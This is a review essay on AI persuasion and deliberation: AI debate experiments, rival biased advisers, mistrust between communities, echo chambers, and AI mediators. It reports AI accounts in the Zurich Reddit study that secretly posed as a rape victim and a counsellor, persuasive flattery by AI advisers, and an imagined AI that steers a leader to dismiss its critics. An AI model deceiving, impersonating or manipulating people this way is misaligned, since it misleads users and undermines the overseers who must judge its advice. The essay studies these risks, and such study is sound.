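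For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources and answering the participant's questions. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

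The single adviser was especially harmful when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Judges then kept their correct answer in only 49.3% of sessions. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. The sceptics also did better with debate than with one adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

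Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technical topics, and each participant judged only one debate. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short statements. They wrote at the same time because judges may favour whoever speaks last. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but judges were choosing between two answers, so their 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve.

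Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who discussed the debate with one another were no more accurate afterwards. If Alice wants help from friends, she may do better to collect their separate verdicts than to ask them to agree on one.

A listener should be more careful about letting an AI judge the debate for her. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

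These experiments also used evenly matched debaters, but Bob may be able to afford a better AI than his opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful AI systems could decide contests of persuasion. A weaker judge may also struggle to supervise much stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

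### Political questions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which two persuasive AIs argue opposite sides of a political question in front of human listeners. Studies usually give each participant one AI that argues for one side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, some participants talked to a chatbot that opposed a higher minimum wage, and others to one that supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

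In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), AIs debated subjective questions, with language models rather than people as judges. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already seemed to believe. If both AIs lean the same way, the opposing side of a political debate may therefore get a weaker advocate.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an AI softened their position and thought better of their opponents. But their improved feelings toward those opponents had partly faded by the next session.

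Studies that don't involve AI give no clear prediction either. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) analyses a survey in which people read seven arguments for and seven against a way of generating electricity. It notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether balanced arguments make people more moderate or more extreme. A debate about abortion or immigration might therefore help Alice see what each side leaves out, or might just give her better arguments for what she already thinks.

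### When biased advisers cancel out

In a debate, each AI must oppose the other. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, instead studied a user who consults several self-interested AIs with different goals. They found that the user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI if some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own.

Suppose Alice is buying a washing machine and cares equally about quality and a low price. One vendor's AI gives quality a weight of 0.9 and price 0.1, and another's gives quality 0.1 and price 0.9. Neither AI's weights match hers, but the average of the two does, at 0.5 each for quality and price.

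She can choose between two machines. The expensive one scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for price, and the cheap one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows how much each party values each machine under its own weights. A third AI, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, appears below.

| Weights (quality/price) | Expensive machine | Cheap machine | Gain if Alice buys the cheap one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.5/0.5) | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
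| AI that favours quality (0.9/0.1) | 0.83 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| AI that favours a low price (0.1/0.9) | 0.27 | 0.87 | +0.60 |
| AI that mostly favours quality (0.8/0.2) | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.10 |

If Alice is about to buy the expensive machine because she doesn't know enough about the cheap one, the AI that favours a low price gains by telling her more about it. More generally, her weights are the average of the two AIs' weights, so her gain is always the average of theirs. So whenever full information would make her better off, at least one of the AIs gains by providing it, and the two can't settle into a pattern that keeps her misinformed.

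The condition fails if the AI that favours a low price is replaced with the one whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2, because no mix of 0.9 and 0.8 comes to 0.5. Both AIs then lose if Alice buys the cheap machine, so neither has a reason to tell her about it. She is no better informed with two competing advisers than she would be with one.

Collina and colleagues prove a more general version for goals that match only roughly. If some mix of the AIs' goals is within ε of Alice's values on a scale from 0 to 1, her expected result is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI could achieve for her, even if she doesn't know which mix it is. This version assumes that she knows how each AI behaves and responds in the best possible way, and that one fully helpful AI could tell her which choice is best. They also prove results for a less strategic Alice and for one who tests all the AIs and then uses only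 the best.

One example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI favours its sponsor's drugs, but if every relevant company takes part, these preferences cancel out and leave the patients' interests. This works when the doctor is choosing between two companies' drugs, but it would fail if the question were whether the patient needs a drug at all, since all the companies gain from a prescription.

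Collina and colleagues also tested how often a suitable mix exists, using survey answers, film ratings and ethical judgments. Mixes of AI systems matched people's views, or a simulated person's, better than any single system did. This is encouraging, but the theorem assumes that Alice's goals are fixed, a limitation that matters more for deliberation. It protects a buyer who already knows how much she cares about price. If the AIs can also persuade her to care less about price, or if she is talking to them to find out how much a hen's suffering should count, the theorem doesn't determine which version of her values they should match.

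### An adviser that screens messages

Alice could instead have one AI that works only for her. It could read Bob's message first, search for the other 988 studies, and tell her what he left out.

The adviser could also warn her when a speaker is trying to persuade her. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 issues on which earlier research had found people easy to persuade. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade people reduced the chatbot's effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label had only a small effect. But the adviser would first have to know what Bob intends, and it would have only the same incomplete evidence about him that she has.

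The adviser is also a persuader. When it tells Alice that the twelve studies are unrepresentative, she cannot tell from its words alone whether to believe it. She could ask a second AI to check the first, but then she would have to trust the second, and this regress has no obvious end.

People do not seem to be good at noticing when an adviser deserves less trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation relied on the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%.

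Trust also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Alice might therefore learn to distrust a bad adviser on train times or tax rules, where she soon finds out the answer, but keep trusting it about hens. In one of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

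An adviser can help Alice despite the regress, because she does not need certainty. It helps if it tends to go wrong in different cases from Bob. She can choose it before she hears from him, test it on questions she can check, and have someone audit it. Suppose each of three advisers misses 20% of slanted messages. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of those messages will get past all three. But if they share a blind spot that covers 10% of the messages, adding more advisers with the same blind spot cannot bring the share missed below 10%.

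### Whether rival advisers would be enough

In an online discussion of misaligned AI advisers, one participant argued that people have long lived with untrustworthy advisers. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed democracy. The participant expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless both leaders could no longer understand the issues, even with help from opposing advisers, and the simple default choices had become catastrophic.

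Another participant replied that an AI could have much more influence than a human expert. It might be both a leader's executive assistant and her most trusted adviser, and it would summarise the documents and conversations she relied on. Human advisers have been relatively safe partly because leaders still did most of the thinking about which advisers were telling the truth and what those advisers stood to gain. An AI that took over that thinking might persuade a leader to dismiss the adviser who could have exposed it.

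The first participant agreed that with much more capable systems, people would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy, but he thought this came from the AI's competence and had little to do with persuasion. The two were mostly imagining different levels of capability. They still concluded that rival advisers can work only if Alice hears from them directly and understands enough to compare what they tell her. If one AI summarises the others for her, she effectively has only one adviser.

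### A well-meaning adviser with a bad argument

A 2026 essay shares Wei Dai's worry that a well-meaning AI could permanently win people over to a mistaken moral theory. An AI trained on philosophers' ratings of its arguments will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, correct or not. Nobody can check a theory of how much animals matter as clearly as mathematicians can check a proof.

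As a possible remedy, the essay suggests penalising an AI during training whenever people approve of an argument that is provably wrong. This would reward it for being correct and not merely convincing. Its author thinks this particular method probably wouldn't work. Trainers can apply the penalty only where they can prove an argument wrong, so the AI might learn to be careful about mathematics and stay just as persuasive about ethics.

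Debate has the same difficulty. Two AIs might narrow a dispute about hens to a single question, such as whether a brief pain matters less to an animal that will not remember it. Alice can't check the answer the way she checked whether 9 is prime. She would have to rely on her own intuition, which one of the AIs may already have changed.

### An AI that only asks questions

An adviser could help Alice work out her own arguments instead of giving her any. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments on contentious American policies, with 5,000 participants. In some conversations, the AI used a form of Socratic dialogue, asking people to explain the reasons for their views.

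The first experiment, about restricting access to guns on mental health grounds, compared the questioning AI with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions and an AI that only corrected their grammar. People with extreme views moderated them significantly more after talking to the questioning AI than after any of the other three activities.

The second experiment compared questioning with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest for abortion, where the two parties had agreed most to begin with.

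The transcripts suggest that participants considered other perspectives more but did not argue any better. They felt as much in control as people in the comparison groups. A month later, only some of the effects remained, and participants showed little sign of having become more moderate on other issues.

These results give Alice a way to use AI without having to trust its evidence. But the questioning AI still moved people toward moderate views, which aren't always correct. The effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, easily influenced by political leaders or seldom in contact with the other party. An AI working for Bob could also choose its questions to suit him, for instance by asking Alice about her doubts but never about her reasons. And if she has never heard of the other 988 studies, she won't learn of them by reflecting on her own views.

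Premise 5 is too pessimistic about questions that advocates can break down into points Alice can check. On those questions, a capable rival can spare her much of the effort of judging Bob's honesty. The premise is more accurate for questions about values and for arguments so complicated that no one can find the mistake. Even where a rival would help, Alice has to be willing to hear both sides, and she may not be if she already distrusts everyone who disagrees with her.

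## What happens when communities stop trusting each other's arguments

Two groups of honest people can distrust each other's evidence for decades. In the mid-1970s, the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that antibiotics can treat. By the 1990s, angry Lyme patients were sending him death threats. He had come to believe that doctors were diagnosing the disease too readily and giving harmful courses of antibiotics to people who did not need them. Other doctors believed that the infection could survive a short treatment, so only long courses helped. Both sides wanted patients to recover, and they read the same articles. But most physicians came to see the advocates of long treatment as quacks, and the advocates thought that industry interests had biased their critics' research.

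*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models how a split like this can arise without anyone lying. The model is directly relevant to the argument's sixth premise, that a prudent listener discounts what strangers tell her, so insights stay among people who already trust each other.

### How honest people stay divided

In a medical version of the model, Alice and Bob are doctors. Everyone knows that the old treatment works for half of all patients. A new one works for 60%, but the doctors know only that the rate is either 60% or 40%. Each doctor uses the treatment they think is better and reports the results to everyone. Since the old treatment's success rate is already known, the doctors learn only from results of the new one.

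If the doctors trust every report fully, the community always ends up agreeing, usually on the better treatment. The only change in O'Connor and Weatherall's version is that a doctor doubts a colleague's report more the further his belief is from hers. Nobody lies, and everyone still sees every report.

Alice updates her belief with a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which he designed for evidence that a person is unsure about:

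new belief = c × (her belief if Bob's report is accurate) + (1 − c) × (her belief if it is not).

Here c is her confidence that the report is accurate, which the model sets at

c = 1 − (d × m, or 1 if that is smaller) × (1 − p).

Here d is the gap between her belief and Bob's, m is how fast her mistrust grows with that gap, and p is how likely she thought his result was before he reported it. If they agree completely, d is 0 and she trusts him fully. Once d × m reaches 1, his report has no effect on her.

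Suppose Bob starts out 60% sure that the new treatment is better, Alice is 30% sure, and m is 2. Bob tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. He trusts his own result, so his belief rises to 88%. If Alice trusted it too, hers would rise to 68%. But the gap between their starting beliefs, d, was 0.3, and she had given this exact result a 9.4% chance, so c, her confidence that the report is accurate, is 1 − 0.6 × 0.906, or 0.457. If the report is inaccurate, her belief should be 26%. Her new belief is therefore 0.457 × 0.684 + 0.543 × 0.260, or 45%. She can also get this answer by moving 1 − d × m, or 40%, of the way from 30% to 68%.

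Both doctors have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so Alice will discount Bob's next report more heavily than his first. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of mistrust.

| Mistrust (m) | Alice's belief after Bob's first report | Effect of his next report, as a share of its full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 69% |
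| 2 | 45% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 40% | None |

In the last row, Alice can no longer learn about the new treatment. She still prefers the old one and gives it to her patients, and Bob's belief is too far from hers for her to listen to him. Further successes will make Bob more certain and widen the gap.

O'Connor and Weatherall found that disagreement lasts only when m is greater than 1, which means that at some distance people stop listening altogether. When m was exactly 1, communities always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as fully trusting ones. Across all the settings they tried, with communities of 2 to 20 people, half of the simulations ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the settings affect them. More mistrust also left more people with the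 false belief. The damage was usually greater when people treated a distrusted report as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) reports that the pair later found such a split can spread to people's other beliefs. Someone who stops listening also harms the people who learn from her. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) points out that she no longer passes on what the rest of the network knows.

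In this model, partly discounting evidence delays an insight, and only discounting it completely blocks the insight permanently. In the earlier example of ten facts, a little suspicion of Bob made Alice give his evidence much less weight. She can make up the loss with evidence from other sources that she has no reason to suspect of the same bias. More evidence from Bob won't make up for it, because she doubts how he chooses what to show her, and that doubt applies to his next message too. If she thinks Bob's whole community chooses its evidence the way he does, hearing from a hundred of its members will hardly help.

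Alice still has reason to trust some people less than others. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of an uncle who believes that quartz in the ground aligns people's auras. It is reasonable to give less weight to his secret documents about murdered journalists. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that looked much like any other scientific body from the outside but selectively shared misleading results. In a related model by Holman and Bruner, a community with a biased member did better when the others could learn to ignore that member.

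A safer rule might be to distrust sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, rather than sources whose beliefs differ from one's own. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest this rule for scientists, who can count the independent laboratories in their field. The rule would be riskier online, where one person with a thousand AI accounts could make his view look like the majority's.

### Why more contact may not help

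Bringing divided communities into contact works for some groups and fails for others, and *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) explains why. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear outsiders, often by accident. Someone who gets her news from friends who are all professors of aesthetics might learn everything about New York's art scene and miss her country's slide into fascism. If she meets an outsider, she has no particular reason to dismiss him, so contact can burst the bubble.

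People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, even if they hear them often. Nguyen builds on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella into the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, who answered opposing views and also attacked the integrity of anyone who held them. Followers who accepted these attacks had a reason to discount the next critic before hearing the argument.

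Contact with outsiders can even strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a leader tells his followers that outsiders will deny his claims because they are part of a plot. When outsiders do deny them, the followers dismiss the denial, because they expected it whether or not the claims were true. The leader also gains credit for a correct prediction. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. Nguyen gives the real example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking in a Washington restaurant. A believer entered the building with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where he had learned the theory decided that he was a paid actor.

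Persuasive AI makes this kind of warning easy to give and hard to refute. A leader can tell his followers that outsiders now have machines that make any falsehood sound convincing. The more convincing an outsider's argument is, the better it fits the warning. The results of the experiments on AI persuasion also partly support the warning.

Nguyen thinks that much of the reasoning of people in echo chambers is close to rational, given whom they trust, and he does not consider them stupid or indifferent to the truth. He adds that a similar distrust would have served an opponent of the Nazis well in 1930s Germany, when most people around her really were untrustworthy. Alice therefore can't tell that she is in an echo chamber from her community's distrust of outsiders alone. She would have to find out whether the outsiders deserve it, which is hard because her community has already told her whom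 to trust on that question.

Some researchers have dismissed worries about echo chambers because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since a person can read her opponents every day and believe nothing they write.

More exchange among people who already agree can also do harm. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulates people who share individual pieces of evidence before choosing between two options. Groups became less accurate when members could exchange a lot of information and mostly did so with people like themselves, even though nobody was hostile to outsiders.

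### Arguments as a security risk

Wei Dai expects persuasion technology to give people good reasons for this distrust. He imagined a system that could take any conclusion, including a moral one, and produce the arguments most convincing to a target audience. He wrote that people would then be unable to join any discussion "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the things a person cares about directly, such as whether hens suffer.

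Current models will argue for whichever side they are assigned, but in experiments so far, tailoring their arguments to the listener has added little to their persuasiveness. Those experiments did not test how years of exposure would affect someone's values.

A writer who goes by Benquo replied by asking whether most people already live in that world. For them, taking an argument at face value would be a security weakness rather than a way to learn. Without filters they trusted, they would ignore elaborate arguments and use hard-to-fake signs of group membership to judge whether the speaker seemed friendly. This goes further than the learned helplessness Scott Alexander describes, because people would judge whose side the speaker is on instead of judging the argument.

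If Benquo is right, premise 6 describes something old, and AI threatens mainly those who still change their minds when they hear a good argument. His suggestion also raises the question of which signs will stay hard to fake. A language model can copy a group's slang and claim any life story, but years of shared work or a meeting in person would be harder to fake. People who rely on the harder signs may end up trusting only those they know face to face.

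The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing when GPT-3 was among the newest models, thought that people had lived in Benquo's world to some extent for thousands of years. He doubted that AI would drive everyone mad. He expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve gradually, and he expected the tools to make societies somewhat worse at reasoning together. He considered even this serious because those societies would then be worse at noticing every other problem, including the risks of AI.

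Kokotajlo thought that ideological movements would use AI persuasion tools on their own members, to protect them from rival views, as well as on outsiders. Large movements have more money and more data about people, so he expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, with less disagreement inside each. Truth might win out if every side had equally good tools, but he thought this unlikely. A reader objected that a few people had also controlled printing and radio at first, and that both became more truthful as others began using them. Kokotajlo, who called all of his claims speculation, answered that science and the stock market do seem to move towards the truth over time, but religion and politics do not.

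### Suspicion falls on honest speakers

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose reply changes the poster's mind receives a symbol called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these discussions using AI-run accounts. According to their unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

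About 17% of the AI's replies earned a delta when it was given only the post, and 18% when it was also given a guess at the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits. About 3% of comparable human replies earned one. A model trained to write like successful members of the forum earned deltas for 9% of its replies. The team commented on 1,061 posts but left more than half out of the analysis because they had been deleted. A delta is a public concession, which may not last. The researchers report that no user suggested during the four months that an AI had written the replies.

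The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. Benquo thought people rely on personal signals of this kind. The moderators filed a complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit began making legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

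Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch wrote that if such bots became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Another reader replied that the words had the same effect whoever wrote them. These are reactions and predictions, and neither Gilbert nor the moderators reported figures on whether the forum's users became harder to persuade.

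In other settings, suspicion of AI use has made people trust honest writers less. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written without AI. Participants trusted a host less when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. In six later experiments with over 4,600 participants, people could not reliably tell AI-written profiles from human ones, so they probably suspect many of the wrong people.

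Trust may fall most when readers are unsure who wrote what. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written text less when they believe it is mixed with human writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who weren't told how a research summary was written often suspected AI, even if a person had written all of it. Readers who were told that an AI had helped trusted the summary more.

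The last result conflicts with 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. These findings are also hard to reconcile with the earlier labelling study, in which policy messages persuaded people about as well with an AI label as without one. Perhaps readers can use an argument about college athletes whoever wrote it, while a host's description of himself is valuable because it comes from him. If so, suspicion will do the most damage to personal testimony, which is often what one group has to offer another.

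Evidence that suspicion spreads to whole communities is weaker. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), which studies an AI writing aid for online mental health support, people feared that once such tools were common, readers would doubt every reply, an effect the study calls "authorship spillover". A survey in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) found that more than half of respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts and worried that it made people less motivated to take part. Both studies report what people expect or feel, not a measured fall in trust.

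Suspicion can also help dishonest speakers. If people know that AI can fake recordings, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob told his AI to mislead her, and then she hears a recording of him doing it. Suppose also that such a recording would surface 50% of the time if he were guilty and 1% of the time if he were innocent. Her estimate should rise to 85%. If enemies also circulate convincing fakes of one speaker in five, whether guilty or innocent, the same recording should raise her estimate to only 24%.

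These numbers are invented, and the experiments on Airbnb profiles and research summaries did not test whether liars benefit. They did find an audience that is already suspicious of genuine material, which is one thing a liar needs.

### Insights that carry their own check

Mistrust interferes least with the spread of insights that listeners can check for themselves. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A mathematician could learn from a proof by people she despises if they wrote it in a formal language, because software can check every step. Somebody would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they say it means.

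People can also check an experiment by repeating it, but only if they are willing to. In the model, Alice got stuck at 40% confidence that the new treatment was better. If she gave it to ten of her own patients and it worked for six, as it does on average, her confidence would rise to about 60%, and she would keep using it. But she doesn't want to try it, because she thinks it is probably worse for them. Her patients miss out on a better treatment because of her mistrust, even though she could test it herself.

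Most scientific evidence is harder to check than this. Nguyen says he accepts climate change because he trusts science journalists, who trust scientific institutions. Even if he had gone to the Arctic to help drill the samples, he could not have analysed them. A climatologist who can analyse them still relies on statisticians, chemists and the programmers of her software. Most people could check the evidence in principle, but it would take far too much work, so they need to trust someone who has done it.

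Moral views may have no such check. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject in which no empirical test can show whether someone is an expert, and he suggests that morality and aesthetics may be examples. Suppose Bob's community has thought for years about how much a hen's suffering should count, and has reached a better answer than Alice's. Alice can look for contradictions in its reasoning and ask whether its principles fit her other judgments, but many incompatible views would pass those tests. At some point, she has to decide how far to rely on the community's judgment, which she distrusts.

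This narrows the sixth premise considerably. Mistrust can confine an insight to the group that found it, even if the group is honest and tells everyone, but only when outsiders discount the group completely and cannot or will not check for themselves. Mathematics would survive widespread mistrust much better than ethics. Medicine would be somewhere in between, depending on whether each side was willing to repeat the other's trials.

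### Separation, agreements and shared histories

Christiano suggested several ways for Alice and Bob to cope with possible manipulation. The simplest is to deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, before they come together again. They could still trade or cooperate in other ways but would not really learn from each other.

Separation can help, because groups that ignore each other for a while explore more ideas than a community that agrees too early. O'Connor and Weatherall note that this temporary diversity might help people test every plausible theory. But someone eventually has to start listening again. While they are apart, Alice or Bob may decide to treat the other as an enemy, and Christiano thinks good-faith negotiation could then be very hard. They will need a great deal of trust when they meet again, and they will have had no chance to build it while apart.

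Alice and Bob could instead agree early on not to race ahead of each other or use certain kinds of manipulation. Larger societies could do the same, or divide into communities with their own agreements. Christiano thinks it may be important to act early if people start to suspect someone of bending the rules to gain power. Wei Dai thought almost nobody was doing the work of defining manipulation and making and enforcing agreements against it.

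ChangeMyView shows why a definition is not enough. The forum clearly banned AI-generated comments, but the Zurich team broke the rule for months without anyone noticing. The team had planned to tell the forum when the experiment ended, which a manipulator would not have done. A rule against undisclosed AI accounts is also much easier to define than a rule against choosing studies for their effect. So an agreement works only if Alice can detect violations or trusts Bob to keep his word when she can't.

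Fear of the other side can also undermine an agreement that both sides want. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, discuss research by Braley and colleagues on the "subversion dilemma", in which people who value democratic norms may abandon them because they expect their opponents to exploit them. Braley and colleagues also found that people supported the norms more strongly after someone corrected their mistaken beliefs about their opponents. This is encouraging because it suggests some mistrust rests on a factual error, but the correction has to come from a source the mistrustful person will believe.

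Christiano's more exotic proposals deal with meeting again after a separation. Alice and Bob could share detailed histories of what they did while apart. In Habermas's view, people show that they are sincere through their conduct, and Bob's history would give Alice some of his conduct to judge. But Bob could leave things out or have an AI invent them. Alice would need a record that began before either of them had a reason to falsify it, and she would have to trust whoever kept it.

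They could also each join a new community created for the purpose, whose origins everyone could verify. This resembles the small, high-trust communities that the commenter on Christiano's essay thought would survive. One Retraction Watch reader already belonged to something like this, a close Reddit group devoted to a faction in a 15-year-old video game. The reader knew many of its members well and had no doubt that they were all human, but another reader advised checking some of them again. A new community would have the same difficulty when admitting people, because its members would have to trust whoever decides whom to admit. Kokotajlo's worry would also apply, since the community's leaders could use persuasion tools on members who had lowered their guard.

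### Go-betweens, human and artificial

Alice and Bob may be able to learn through someone they both trust more than they trust each other. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that independent researchers, perhaps convened by the US National Science Foundation, could review the evidence. In the model with m at 2.5, Alice ignores Bob completely because her belief is 40% and his is 88%, a gap of 48 points. A reviewer at 64% would be 24 points from her, so the reviewer's report would have about 40% of its full effect.

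This works only if the reviewer stays close enough to both sides. An honest reviewer who studies strong evidence for Bob's view will move towards it, and Alice may then decide the reviewer has joined his side. Reviewers would do better to let Alice's side help choose their methods, and to publish those methods before they know the answer. Even then, Alice has to trust the reviewers before she hears what they found.

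An AI could also act as a go-between. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in a small group. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election. The members then vote on the leading statements, criticise the winner and vote again on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

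Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, who took minutes to do what the machine did in seconds. Groups were less divided after the process. The simulated election contributed most to this success. At first, the machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it tended to give minority views too much weight. The main findings also held in a demographically representative sample of people in the UK.

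Alice's mistrust matters less in this design because she only has to decide whether she agrees with a statement, without judging Bob's motives. But she has to trust that the machine represents everyone fairly. It may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and nobody can see why the model favours one draft. She also has to trust that the other members wrote their own opinions. If Bob knew that minority views gained weight after criticism, he could have his AI write criticisms to exploit this.

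Later proposals give AI a wider role. Traditional citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and Enríquez and colleagues think that language models could make deliberation possible for tens of thousands. A model could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and help keep the discussion civil. They want models to support people's thinking but have no part in formal decisions. They also warn that models tend to flatter users and reinforce extreme opinions, and that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. A community that already feels ignored would therefore have good reason to ask who had tested the summaries.

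A mediator of this kind is also better at finding agreement than at passing on knowledge. The Habermas Machine picks statements, true or not, that people are likely to endorse. If Alice and Bob both wrongly believe that hens barely feel pain, that belief could become their common ground.
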